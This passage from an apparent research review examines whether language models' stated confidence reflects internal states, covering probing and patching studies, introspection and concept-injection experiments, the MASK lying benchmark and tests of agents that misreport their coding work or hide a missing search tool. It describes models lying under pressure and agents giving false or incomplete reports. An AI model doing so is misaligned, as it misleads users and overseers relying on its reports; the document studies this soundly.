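To test whether Gemma needs the newline state, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced that state with its average over 50 highly rated and 50 poorly rated answers, which removed whatever was specific to the current answer. This only partially disrupted the ratings, with the largest effect at layer 25, so Gemma could apparently get some of the same information elsewhere.

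In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) found where the model's stated confidence might come from. They asked Gemma to judge whether its own answers were right and measured its success with d′, which is 0 when a model says "right" as often for wrong answers as for right ones. Corrupting the answer lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the newline state at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. But when the answer was intact, replacing the newline state with an average made no difference.

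Doing the same to the last token of the answer caused severe damage in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when the researchers replaced only that token's state and 0.31 when they also replaced the newline state. The two tokens therefore seem to carry overlapping information. The newline state is enough to support much of the judgment but isn't necessary for it.

#### Swapping states between answers

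Steering and patching do not rule out that the newline state holds the answer's content and the model works out its confidence from that content later. To test this, the researchers copied the newline state from one prompt, the donor, into another, the recipient. In some swaps, the two answers had similar confidence ratings, so the copied state introduced different content without a change in confidence. In others, one answer had a high rating and the other a low one.

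Swaps of the second kind shifted the recipient's rating toward the donor's by more than foreign content alone could explain, so something related to confidence transfers with the state. The effect was strongest at layer 26.

The donor's state might still carry information about the question. The researchers matched donors and recipients on length but not on subject or difficulty. If Gemma gives low ratings mostly on obscure subjects, the donor's state could contain a signal for "obscure subject" that lowers the rating.

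*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* used a steering method that avoids this problem. It compared hidden states for the same question under 11 prompts that called for different levels of confidence, so subject and difficulty cancelled out. On mathematics problems, steering moved the average stated confidence of Llama 3.1 8B from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%. However, because the prompts told the model how confident to be, the steering may have acted on the model's compliance with an instruction rather than on any evaluation of its chances of being correct.

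### Blocking the flow of information

In a language model, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on the states of earlier ones. Researchers can block the link between any two tokens. If Gemma computed its confidence at the colon, blocking the colon's links to the question and answer should disrupt the rating.

The researchers tried this with the original prompt, in which more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the newline from the colon, and with a much shorter one that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The table shows the share of ratings that changed; the figures for the short prompt are peak values.

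| Blocked link | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| From the colon to the control token | about 10% | about 10% |
| From the colon to the question and answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| From the colon to the newline | no effect | about 21% |
| From the newline to the answer | not reported | about 20% |
| From all later tokens to the newline | 20% | not reported |
| From all later tokens to the last answer token | 50% | not reported |
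| The same, but the newline keeps its link | 20% | not reported |
| From all later tokens to the whole answer | 70% | not reported |
| The same, but the newline keeps its link | 40% | not reported |

Blocking the colon's link to the question and answer changed no more ratings than blocking its link to the control token, so the model doesn't seem to compute confidence at the colon directly from the question and answer. With the short prompt, blocking the colon's link to the newline had about twice the effect of the control, mostly at layers 30–36. Blocking the newline's link to the answer had its effect earlier, at layers 22–28. Information apparently flows from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

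With the long prompt, blocking the direct link from the newline to the colon had no effect. The researchers' explanation is that the information can travel through the instructions in between. This fits with another result, in which blocking the links from the newline to every later token changed 20% of ratings.

The same explanation allows for some computation on request. The tokens in the instructions come after the request has begun, and they can also attend to the answer. The model could evaluate the answer at those tokens and pass the result to the colon, and blocking only the colon from attending to the answer would not reveal this. When the newline was the only later token that could attend to the answer, 40% of ratings still changed. The researchers say that their blocking experiments rule out computation on request, but the evidence is much stronger for the colon than for the tokens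 before it. In their conclusion, they more cautiously describe the stored evaluation as the dominant route and say that other routes may contribute.

### Other prompts, subjects and models

The main pattern also appeared when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics questions and multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers did not test small changes in wording or instructions to answer confidently or uncertainly. Such changes might alter the stored state, or only how the model turns it into words.

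The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results, except that steering had a weaker effect. Its ratings were better calibrated than Gemma's (ECE 0.06) but separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.65).

The researchers also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model from Mistral AI. They allowed up to 1,024 tokens for its trace and answer, then showed both to the model and asked for a confidence rating. About 92% of its ratings were "Almost certain". When the researchers corrupted the question, trace and answer, restoring the newline state recovered a substantial part of the rating. Swaps again shifted ratings toward the donor's.

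Replacing Magistral's newline state with an average had no more effect than doing the same at the control token. Probes showed that information about the coming rating built up along the trace and was about as easy to read at the trace's last token as at the newline. This may explain the result, because the information could reach the colon without passing through the newline.

Even Magistral had to give its rating without any reasoning about its confidence, because the prompt again forbade explanation. These experiments therefore don't cover a model that writes out reasons to doubt its answer before giving a percentage.

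### What the stored state contains

The stored state might be no more than a record of how probable the model found its own words. To test this, the researchers took the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and computed six summaries: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. They then measured how much of the variation in Gemma's ratings each set of predictors could explain, on a scale where 1 means all of it:

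share added by the newline state = R²(state and probabilities) − R²(probabilities alone)

The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance. Adding the newline state at layer 40 explained another 38%. That amount depends on how one fits the probe. In another analysis with a different setting, the newline state alone explained about 75%.

The team also intervened at the last token before the answer, whose state produces the answer's first word. Steering, restoring or averaging that state did not affect the rating, and the state explained only about 20% of the variance in the rating. Producing the answer and rating it therefore seem to be partly separate processes. The separation may be less clear in other tasks, since in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) the state just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence.

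The researchers interpret the extra information as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Even with this information, Gemma's ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75).

#### Readiness to stand by an answer

The lead researcher later proposed a different interpretation of the extra information. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a separate prompt, each model then chose whether to show its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". On average, the ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

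That gap alone would not prove much. If a model withheld every answer rated below some threshold, its ratings would predict the decision perfectly even if they were honest but noisy estimates of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could explain. In the four models that did not write reasoning traces, the remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). This supports the new interpretation if token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct.

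Hidden states gave a similar result. In Gemma 4 31B, a newer model, a probe at the newline predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 before the model had received the second prompt. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. In Gemma 3 27B, probes also predicted the decision better than correctness.

The rating prompt defines "Highly likely" as an 80–90% chance that the answer is correct. If this interpretation is right, a model that chooses this phrase may instead be accurately reporting how ready it is to stand by the answer. That complicates the question of sincerity, because the statement would match an internal result other than the probability the phrase describes.

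### How the rating can depart from the state

A rating can also leave out information that the stored state contains. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict which of its own wrong answers Gemma would recognize as wrong when it checked them. A probe of the model's state at the newline predicted this with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.74 for its stated confidence.

Other models also contain information about accuracy that their confidence ratings don't express. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* compared two probes in Qwen2.5 7B, one for accuracy and one for stated confidence. The probes read nearly independent directions in the hidden states, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite). Raising the model's stated confidence can therefore leave its internal estimate of accuracy almost unchanged.

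A related measurement suggests that the similarity between the directions for confidence and accuracy depends on how researchers ask for the rating. The similarity was up to 0.26 when the model rated its chances without solving the problem, but fell as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and gave a rating in the same reply. The main Gemma experiments collected answers and ratings in separate prompts, so their results may not carry over to replies that combine the two.

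In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) found a source of inflated confidence ratings at the last token of the prompt, the counterpart of the colon token in Gemma. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about 3 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they substituted the correct one and measured how the model's confidence changed. They then studied the cases in which the model was much more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

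In those cases, a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, pushed the model toward high confidence ratings. Much the same group appeared across different sets of questions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the output of the top ten components with an average, ECE on one set fell from 0.492 to 0.295 for the Qwen model and from 0.570 to 0.018 for the Llama model. If a model is usually wrong, lowering every rating could produce much of that improvement, even if the model got no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

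## Whether a model can predict its own errors better than another model can

A model's confidence figures can be well calibrated merely because it has learned to lower them for obscure subjects, and another model could make the same adjustment. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) distinguishes difficulty, which describes a problem relative to a population of answerers, from confidence, which concerns one model and its response. The evaluation that Gemma stores after its answer could reflect either.

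Privileged knowledge is information about a model's own success that nobody can recover from outside the model. An answer can be sincere without privileged knowledge, because sincerity only requires the stated confidence to match the model's internal estimate. If that estimate depends only on the question's difficulty, a user could learn as much by asking a different model.

Other models can sometimes predict a model's errors better than it can. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) collected confidence judgments from 20 models and averaged them. The average predicted a model's success better than the model's own confidence did in all but one case, where the two were nearly equal. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a small separate model that rates other models' answers. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the answering models' stated confidence. It could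 still rank right answers above wrong ones on 397 questions where the models disagreed, so it wasn't only judging how hard the questions were.

Both comparisons use models' reports about themselves. A model might have privileged knowledge that is missing from those reports and detectable only in its hidden states.

### Comparing probes on two models' hidden states

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged knowledge in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered factual recall questions from Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and mathematics questions from MATH and GSM1K. The researchers withheld the documents that HotpotQA normally supplies so that the models had to answer from memory.

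To test Llama, for example, the researchers gave it a question and recorded its hidden state at the question's last token, before it started answering. They trained a probe to predict from this state whether Llama would answer correctly. Then they gave Gemma the same question and trained a second probe to predict, from Gemma's hidden state, whether Llama would answer correctly. If Llama's states contain privileged knowledge, the first probe should have the higher AUROC. The researchers repeated this at every fifth layer and averaged the results.

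On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no general advantage in predicting its errors. Gemma's states predicted Gemma's factual errors slightly better than other models' states did. But Gemma's states were also the best outside predictor in seven of the nine factual comparisons, so they may represent questions better. In mathematics, probes on other models' states predicted errors as well as probes on the model's own states for all three models.

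Ashuach and colleagues identified a confound that could hide any privileged knowledge models have of their own errors in this test. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain private information about whether Gemma will succeed. Since Llama usually succeeds on the same questions, a probe can use that information to predict Llama's results too. The full test could therefore show no gap even if each model had privileged knowledge.

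### The test on disagreements

The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. TriviaQA had between 1,588 and 2,320 such questions out of 10,000, depending on the pair of models.

The probes were not retrained on these questions, because Llama is wrong on every one that Gemma gets right, and vice versa. A probe trained only on such disagreements could learn to detect Gemma's success from Gemma's states and predict the reverse for Llama. It would then predict Llama's results well while using only information about Gemma. Training on the full set removes this shortcut, because when Gemma succeeds there, Llama usually does too.

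On the disagreements, each model's own states predicted its factual errors better than the other models' states did in all nine combinations of model and question set. The table shows the AUROC advantage in a second version of the comparison, which adds the larger Qwen3 32B as both a model to predict and an outside predictor.

| Model | Mintaka: all | Mintaka: disagreements | TriviaQA: all | TriviaQA: disagreements | HotpotQA: all | HotpotQA: disagreements |
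|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.017 | +0.023 | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.002 | +0.032 | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.005 | +0.016 | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

Ashuach and colleagues summarize the factual advantage as about 5%. This appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC:

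share closed = (own − outside) / (1 − outside)

If the outside probe scores 0.50 and the model's own probe scores 0.525, the share is 5%, although the scores differ by only 0.025.

The probes were also poor predictors on these questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply that its own probe had an AUROC of about 0.75 on all questions but only 0.53 on the disagreements, where the outside probe was at chance. Averaging over layers hides some of the signal, and at the best layer the advantage for the three smaller models ranged from 0.03 to 0.08. Even so, most of what a probe can predict about a model's factual errors can also be predicted from another model.

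The gap may exaggerate how much a model's own states add. A probe trained on Gemma's states to predict Llama's success learns that signs of Gemma's success also favor Llama. On the disagreements, Gemma's success always means Llama's failure, so relying on those signs lowers the probe's score. Part of the gap could therefore come from this handicap and not from extra information in Llama's states. The gap would still be evidence of privileged knowledge in one of the two models, because the handicap arises only if Gemma's states contain information specific to Gemma's success.

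#### What the factual advantage may consist of

The advantage first appeared around layers 10 to 15 and grew toward the final layers. This fits the researchers' explanation that the model's own states show whether it has retrieved the fact from memory. Two models can understand a question equally well even if only one has learned the answer.

Much of the general ability to predict errors seems to come from how familiar the people and places in a question are. In a separate test, Ashuach and colleagues gave the model only the names and nouns from each question. On the factual sets, a probe kept 54% to 75% of its above-chance performance.

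#### Why mathematics may differ

In mathematics, a model's own states gave no advantage in predicting its errors, even on questions where the models disagreed. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, probes of another model's states usually did better, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 questions. The researchers suggest that a mathematics problem's difficulty lies in its structure, which any model can read from the question.

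Timing may also explain the result. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had written any of its solution. If the model then makes an arithmetic slip on the tenth line, that earlier state may contain no sign of it. The result therefore doesn't rule out privileged knowledge that develops while a model works on a problem.

The probes also can't show whether a model uses its privileged knowledge when it states its confidence. Ashuach and colleagues measured what a classifier could extract from hidden states, and did not ask the models to state their confidence.

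### Reports that an outsider could have made

Researchers call a model's ability to report its own states introspection. Many apparent successes don't require information that only the model has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes an example, in which a 2025 study found that a model could identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. Siyuan Song and co-authors then asked a model for a "crazy" sentence, and it generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. When they asked for a factual sentence, it reported a low one. Another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

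*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a similar problem in two experiments that earlier researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, Li Ji-An and co-authors sorted sentences into two groups using a number computed from a model's hidden state for each sentence. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels, then asked it to label new ones. Because the labels came from hidden states, labeling the new sentences correctly seemed to require access to those states.

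Singh and colleagues trained a probe that saw only the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers a model assigns to tokens before its first layer processes them. The probe was at least as accurate as the model, so the sentences themselves contained enough information for the task. In another version, the groups were based on whether actions were ethical. When the researchers shuffled these labels before deriving the groups, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This drop is weaker evidence than the probe's success, because a model with access to its states might still be unable to learn an arbitrary grouping from a few examples.

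The other experiment used prompts that contradicted a model's memory, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict how strongly its hidden states represented one of the competing beliefs, choosing from three levels. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42% to 54% of the time. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% to 57% of the time.

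Neither experiment asked models to predict whether their answers were correct. The comparison with input embeddings shows that these particular tasks don't require introspection but, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out that models can introspect.

### Concept injection

The strongest positive evidence comes from experiments that change a model's hidden states to represent something absent from its input. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models at Anthropic, their developer. To represent a concept such as "dust", he recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then added the result to the model's hidden states while telling the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asking whether it detected one.

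A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before mentioning the concept, then named the concept correctly and coherently. When the thought was injected at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought.

Lindsey also tested some simpler explanations. An injection might just make a model more likely to say yes, so he tried the same injections with unrelated questions that the model normally answered with no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. He also told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which gave it another way to mention the injected word. It still detected the injection in 18% of trials.

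In another experiment in the study, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the model's hidden states from before the word, it was more likely to accept the word as intentional. The model's account of its output therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

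These results show that a model's report can depend on an internal state that the input doesn't reveal. But they concern injected concepts, not confidence in answers. A model that can detect an injected concept such as "dust" in its hidden states may be unable to detect that it has the wrong birth year for a novelist. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed and that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation.

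#### Whether the reports concern the injection itself

An injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could detect it by responding to anything odd. To test this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its hidden states. They used models with public weights because outsiders cannot alter Claude's hidden states.

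Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B at first gave results like Claude's, with few false alarms and some correct detections. But they also classified many of the trials with obsessive prompts as injections. When given the option to report a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. Their reports could therefore come from a general response to irregularity.

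That explanation alone doesn't account for Opus 4.1 naming the right concept. But Lindsey's injection continued while the model wrote its reply. A general anomaly signal could have produced the "yes", and the injected concept could then have made its own name more likely. Lindsey's requirement that detection come first doesn't rule this out.

#### Confidence in reports of tampering

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models with up to 15 billion parameters whether someone had altered their computation. None could tell trials with a real alteration from trials without one. In the largest set of trials, which covered two of the models, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance.

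For the same two models, a probe at the altered layer identified the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so the information was available in their hidden states. Ferrara also trained a version of Qwen2.5 7B to report the alterations, and it classified all 200 test trials correctly. Most of these alterations did not correspond to meaningful concepts, which may partly explain the contrast with Opus 4.1. Lindsey found that random changes had to be stronger for Claude to notice them.

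In two of the eight models, confidence predicted whether the model correctly reported if it had been tampered with (AUROC 0.647 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.587 for GLM-4-9B). Qwen2.5 7B denied tampering in every usable trial, so its report was correct exactly when Ferrara had changed nothing. Its confidence in that denial averaged 0.858 without tampering and 0.620 with it. These results are not evidence that the models knew which of their ordinary answers were right.

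The alteration evidently affected the number the model gave but not its yes-or-no answer. However, damage to the computation could lower a model's confidence without the model detecting the damage. The two models also had the two highest of the eight scores, and Ferrara did not correct for choosing them afterwards. He considers only the Qwen result established.

### What each side would accept as proof

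The researchers disagree partly because they set different standards. Ashuach and colleagues say a model has privileged knowledge if its own states predict its success better than any other model's states do, on questions where the models disagree. Their results on factual questions meet this standard. The standard doesn't require the model to report anything, and it doesn't specify how the model uses the information.

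Aoki and colleagues say a model has privileged access to information if it can access that information through its internal states, but an outsider who sees only its input and output cannot reliably recover it. Song and co-authors use a stricter standard, under which a model's self-report must be more reliable than any method, such as a probe, that an outsider could use with no more computation.

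Lindsey requires a model's report about its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state without relying on the model's own written output. He also requires the model to internally represent being in that state before it reports it. He thinks his experiments meet the earlier requirements, but he offers only indirect evidence for the last.

The last requirement is the main point of dispute. Singh and colleagues agree that privileged access is necessary but argue that it isn't enough, because every computation in a language model uses hidden states. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state became unusually large could be accurate without monitoring anything. They would look for a representation of the model's own processing that responds to the right condition even when its usual cue is absent. In the example, it should respond to an alteration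 that leaves the state's size unchanged, but not to a large state that nobody has altered. They would also look for signs that the model uses this representation to adjust its confidence or to hedge. This evidence would strengthen the case but wouldn't settle it.

By this standard, some well-controlled positive results remain ambiguous. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and co-authors, who trained GPT-4o to make choices using random weights for features such as a flat's size or price. The training examples never stated the weights, yet the model's later reports of them correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Models without that training could not guess the weights. GPT-4o must therefore have used information from its training, but it could have reported a stored fact about its preferences without observing itself making a choice.

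*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports an advantage for self-knowledge. A model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behavior better than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This could be because the explanation comes from the same learned habits as the behavior. It would then satisfy a test of prediction but not the stricter requirement for self-monitoring.

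The disagreement test suggests a more modest standard for stated confidence. Researchers could ask a model how sure it is of its answer, have other models estimate the chance that the answer is right from the same question and answer, and compare the predictions where the models' results differ. If the model's own estimate were more accurate, users would have a reason to ask that model how sure it is, even if its confidence didn't come from introspection in the stricter sense.

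## Reports that contradict what a system believed or found

Sincerity applies to an answer's content as well as its stated confidence. Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for the cheapest kettle in a shop. The assistant searches the catalogue, finds kettles at $40, $55 and $70, and replies that the cheapest costs $55.

Comparing the reply with a log of the search shows that the reply is insincere, because the lowest price in the log is $40 and the price in the reply is $55. Without the log, the shopper might find the $40 kettle on the shop's website, but that would prove only that the reply was false, because the same reply could have come about in several ways.

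| What happened | Sincere? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The search returned $40, $55 and $70 | No | No |
| The search missed the $40 kettle and returned $55 and $70 | Yes | No |
| The search returned all three, but the $40 kettle had just sold out | No | Yes |
| The assistant guessed without searching | No, if it implied that it had searched | No |

The log has to record what reached the model. If the search program found three kettles but passed only two to the model, the program's log would make a sincere reply look insincere.

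Even a complete log can't show why the reply contradicts the search results. The assistant may have overlooked the first result, ruled out the $40 kettle as too small without mentioning it, or followed the shop's instructions to promote the $55 model. Most people would call the reply a lie only in the last case.

### How MASK identifies a lie

When a model answers from memory, there is no search result to compare with its reply. *The MASK Benchmark*, by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, compares two of the model's replies instead. The researchers ask about a fact neutrally and treat the reply as the model's belief. They also put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else. If its answer in that situation conflicts with the belief, they count it as a lie.

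The researchers published 1,000 of the benchmark's 1,500 examples and kept the other 500 private. Each example starts from a proposition with one open value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). People wrote the prompts that apply pressure, because automatically generated ones were poor and repetitive. A prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of an organization that would benefit from a false figure.

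After the pressure prompt, the researchers ask the model about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief, so the example can't count as a lie.

A judge model extracts the value each reply gives for the proposition. A reply that only says what "some people say" counts as giving no value. A program then compares the values, because asking a judge directly whether two replies agreed was unreliable. If B is the model's belief, S its statement under pressure and T the truth, the model lies when S ≠ B and is inaccurate when B ≠ T.

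Whether a model lied therefore doesn't depend on whether its statement is true. A model that consistently puts the poverty rate below 5%, even under pressure, is honest but mistaken. If it switches to "above 5%" under pressure, it counts as lying even though its statement is true, just as the assistant was insincere about the kettle that had sold out.

The researchers' definition of lying also requires an intention to make someone believe the statement. They tried to build this intention into the situations rather than test for it. For example, they left out silly requests, such as saying that the Moon is made of cheese. They also avoided prompts that claimed new evidence, since these might change what the model believes. Only explicit falsehoods count as lies, so a model can withhold the truth without lying.

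*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts give the model a reason to misstate well-known facts or to stand by a falsehood it has already told. Others request that it invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. In the sixth kind, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a different story. The researchers don't need a neutral question for this kind because the prompt itself contains the facts, as the search log did in the kettle example.

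### Lying rates in 2025 and 2026

The researchers tested 30 models available in early 2025. The table gives the share of examples in which six of them lied.

| Model | Lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the lying rate, so evasive replies and cases where the model has no consistent belief count as honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4%, but no model in the main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude must have evaded the question or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of cases.

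The automated judge also introduces error. On 150 examples labeled by people, its verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time, so a difference of 1.6 points, such as the one between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, means little. Scale AI groups models on its public leaderboard by whether their differences are statistically significant. This accounts for chance variation, but not for a judge that makes more errors on one model's style than on another's.

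Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The researchers conclude that larger models know more but are not more honest. Part of the negative correlation could come from the scoring, because larger models more often gave consistent answers to neutral questions, and a response can be scored as a lie only when those answers are consistent. For example, if two models each contradict 40% of their beliefs, but one has consistent beliefs on 90% of the examples and the other on 60%, their lying rates will be 36% and 24%.

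Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an Anthropic summary of results, gives MASK honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic used the 2025 scoring rule, Mythos Preview lied in fewer than 5% of examples. The improvement was not steady, since scores had fallen with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before recovering with Mythos Preview.

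These rates don't show how many replies were honest and how many were evasive. Anthropic also tested its own models. Most of the benchmark has been public since 2025, so a developer could raise a model's score by training it on similar situations without making it more honest in others.

Anthropic also measures how often its models reject a false premise in a user's question. Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time and Haiku 4.5 56.7%. A model that accepts a false premise is insincere only if it believes the premise is false. Without a separate check of what the model believes, this score does not separate dishonesty from ignorance. *The MASK Benchmark* similarly criticizes a 2023 Anthropic report for using "honesty" to mean the accuracy of a model's statements.

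### Whether a neutral answer reveals a belief

MASK relies on the assumption that a model says what it believes when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. One problem is that a model without a settled belief may give consistent answers by chance. Suppose it gives one answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, independently each time and regardless of pressure. The chance that its five neutral answers agree and its answer under pressure differs is

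p⁵(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵p

This is at most about 7%, except for numerical propositions, which have only three neutral questions and a limit of 12.5%. Chance variation therefore can't explain lying rates of 27% to 63%, but it could account for some of the remaining 5% in Mythos Preview.

The researchers also tested whether a model would admit to its lies. After GPT-4o replied, they tried to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its assigned role, and asked whether the reply had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or clearly lying.

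The agreement doesn't show that GPT-4o knew its reply was false while writing it. GPT-4o could have judged the reply afterward by comparing it with the answer it would normally give. In that case, the follow-up was in effect another neutral question, and the agreement shows only that the model's neutral answers are stable. Another model that knew the facts could also have spotted the falsehood from the text alone.

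Another objection is that the model may be playing a role. A model that writes disinformation on request may be like the speaker in Zheng and colleagues' experiment who read a line from a worksheet without asserting it. The user who made the request already knows that the text is false. But such requests don't explain the overall results, because no single kind of pressure produced a disproportionate share of the lies. Text that a model writes in a role could also mislead the people who eventually read it.

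Some evidence suggests that models under pressure can still access the answers they give to neutral prompts. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. If the pressure prompt had changed the models' beliefs, a general request for honesty should have made little difference. However, some of the gain could have come from evasive replies, and both models date from 2023.

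The researchers also compared how often models lied with their preferences between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report. Models that put more value on the honest outcomes lied less often, with a correlation of −0.52 when examples without a consistent belief were included. MASK therefore seems to measure a tendency that shows up elsewhere, but the correlation provides little evidence about whether the neutral answers are beliefs.

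None of these tests would catch the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described. If a model has learned to give a convenient falsehood even in neutral settings, it will answer consistently and MASK will score it as honest. The indirect questions help only if the falsehood hasn't spread to related facts. *The MASK Benchmark* gives the example of a model that names Paris as the capital of France and also gives directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. If training changed both answers, the test would find no contradiction.

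### Agents that misreport their own work

Agents are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The tools can log each command and its result, so researchers can often check an agent's report without knowing what the agent believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, lists four kinds of false claim in coding reports, each of which requires different evidence to check.

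| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed action | "I updated the settings file" | A recorded change to that file |
| Verification | "All the tests pass" | A successful test run after the last change to the code |
| Tool access | "I can't reach the database" | The list of tools and the result of any attempt to connect |
| Ongoing work | "I'll keep watching for errors" | A process that is still running |

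The order of events in the log matters. If an agent runs the tests, sees them pass and then edits the code again, the earlier run doesn't support the claim "All the tests pass" for the final version.

Logs are less useful for checking claims about quality or thought. If an agent says "I reviewed the code carefully," a log can show whether it opened every file, but not how much use it made of them. If an agent changed the code and has no sign that the change failed, its claim that "the bug is fixed" may be sincere but immodest, like the overconfident predictions of success that Kaddour and colleagues found.

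#### OpenAI's tests

In one test, OpenAI selected coding tasks likely to elicit misleading reports. In a second test, it gave models a task that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final messages that failed to mention this. The experimenters know the model did not search because they disabled the tool themselves. The second test also covers omissions, which MASK does not measure. A model that answers correctly from memory still fails if it lets the user think it searched.

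The table shows how many times higher the older model's failure rate was, with each model at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Older and newer model | Misleading coding reports | Missing search tool not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 4 times | 10 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | nearly 8 times | nearly 16 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | more than 3 times | nearly 3 times |

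The results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna come from slightly updated versions of the tests, so the larger ratios aren't proof that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. Users also can't tell from a ratio how often to expect a false report, since a tenfold reduction could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI warns that the rates in the coding test don't represent normal use, because it chose tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products.

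OpenAI also had models redo 50,319 coding tasks taken from its employees' work. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than the tests designed to provoke dishonesty. An automated review flagged low-severity problems in 14.80% of GPT-6 Sol's attempts, compared with 19.67% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that fell most.

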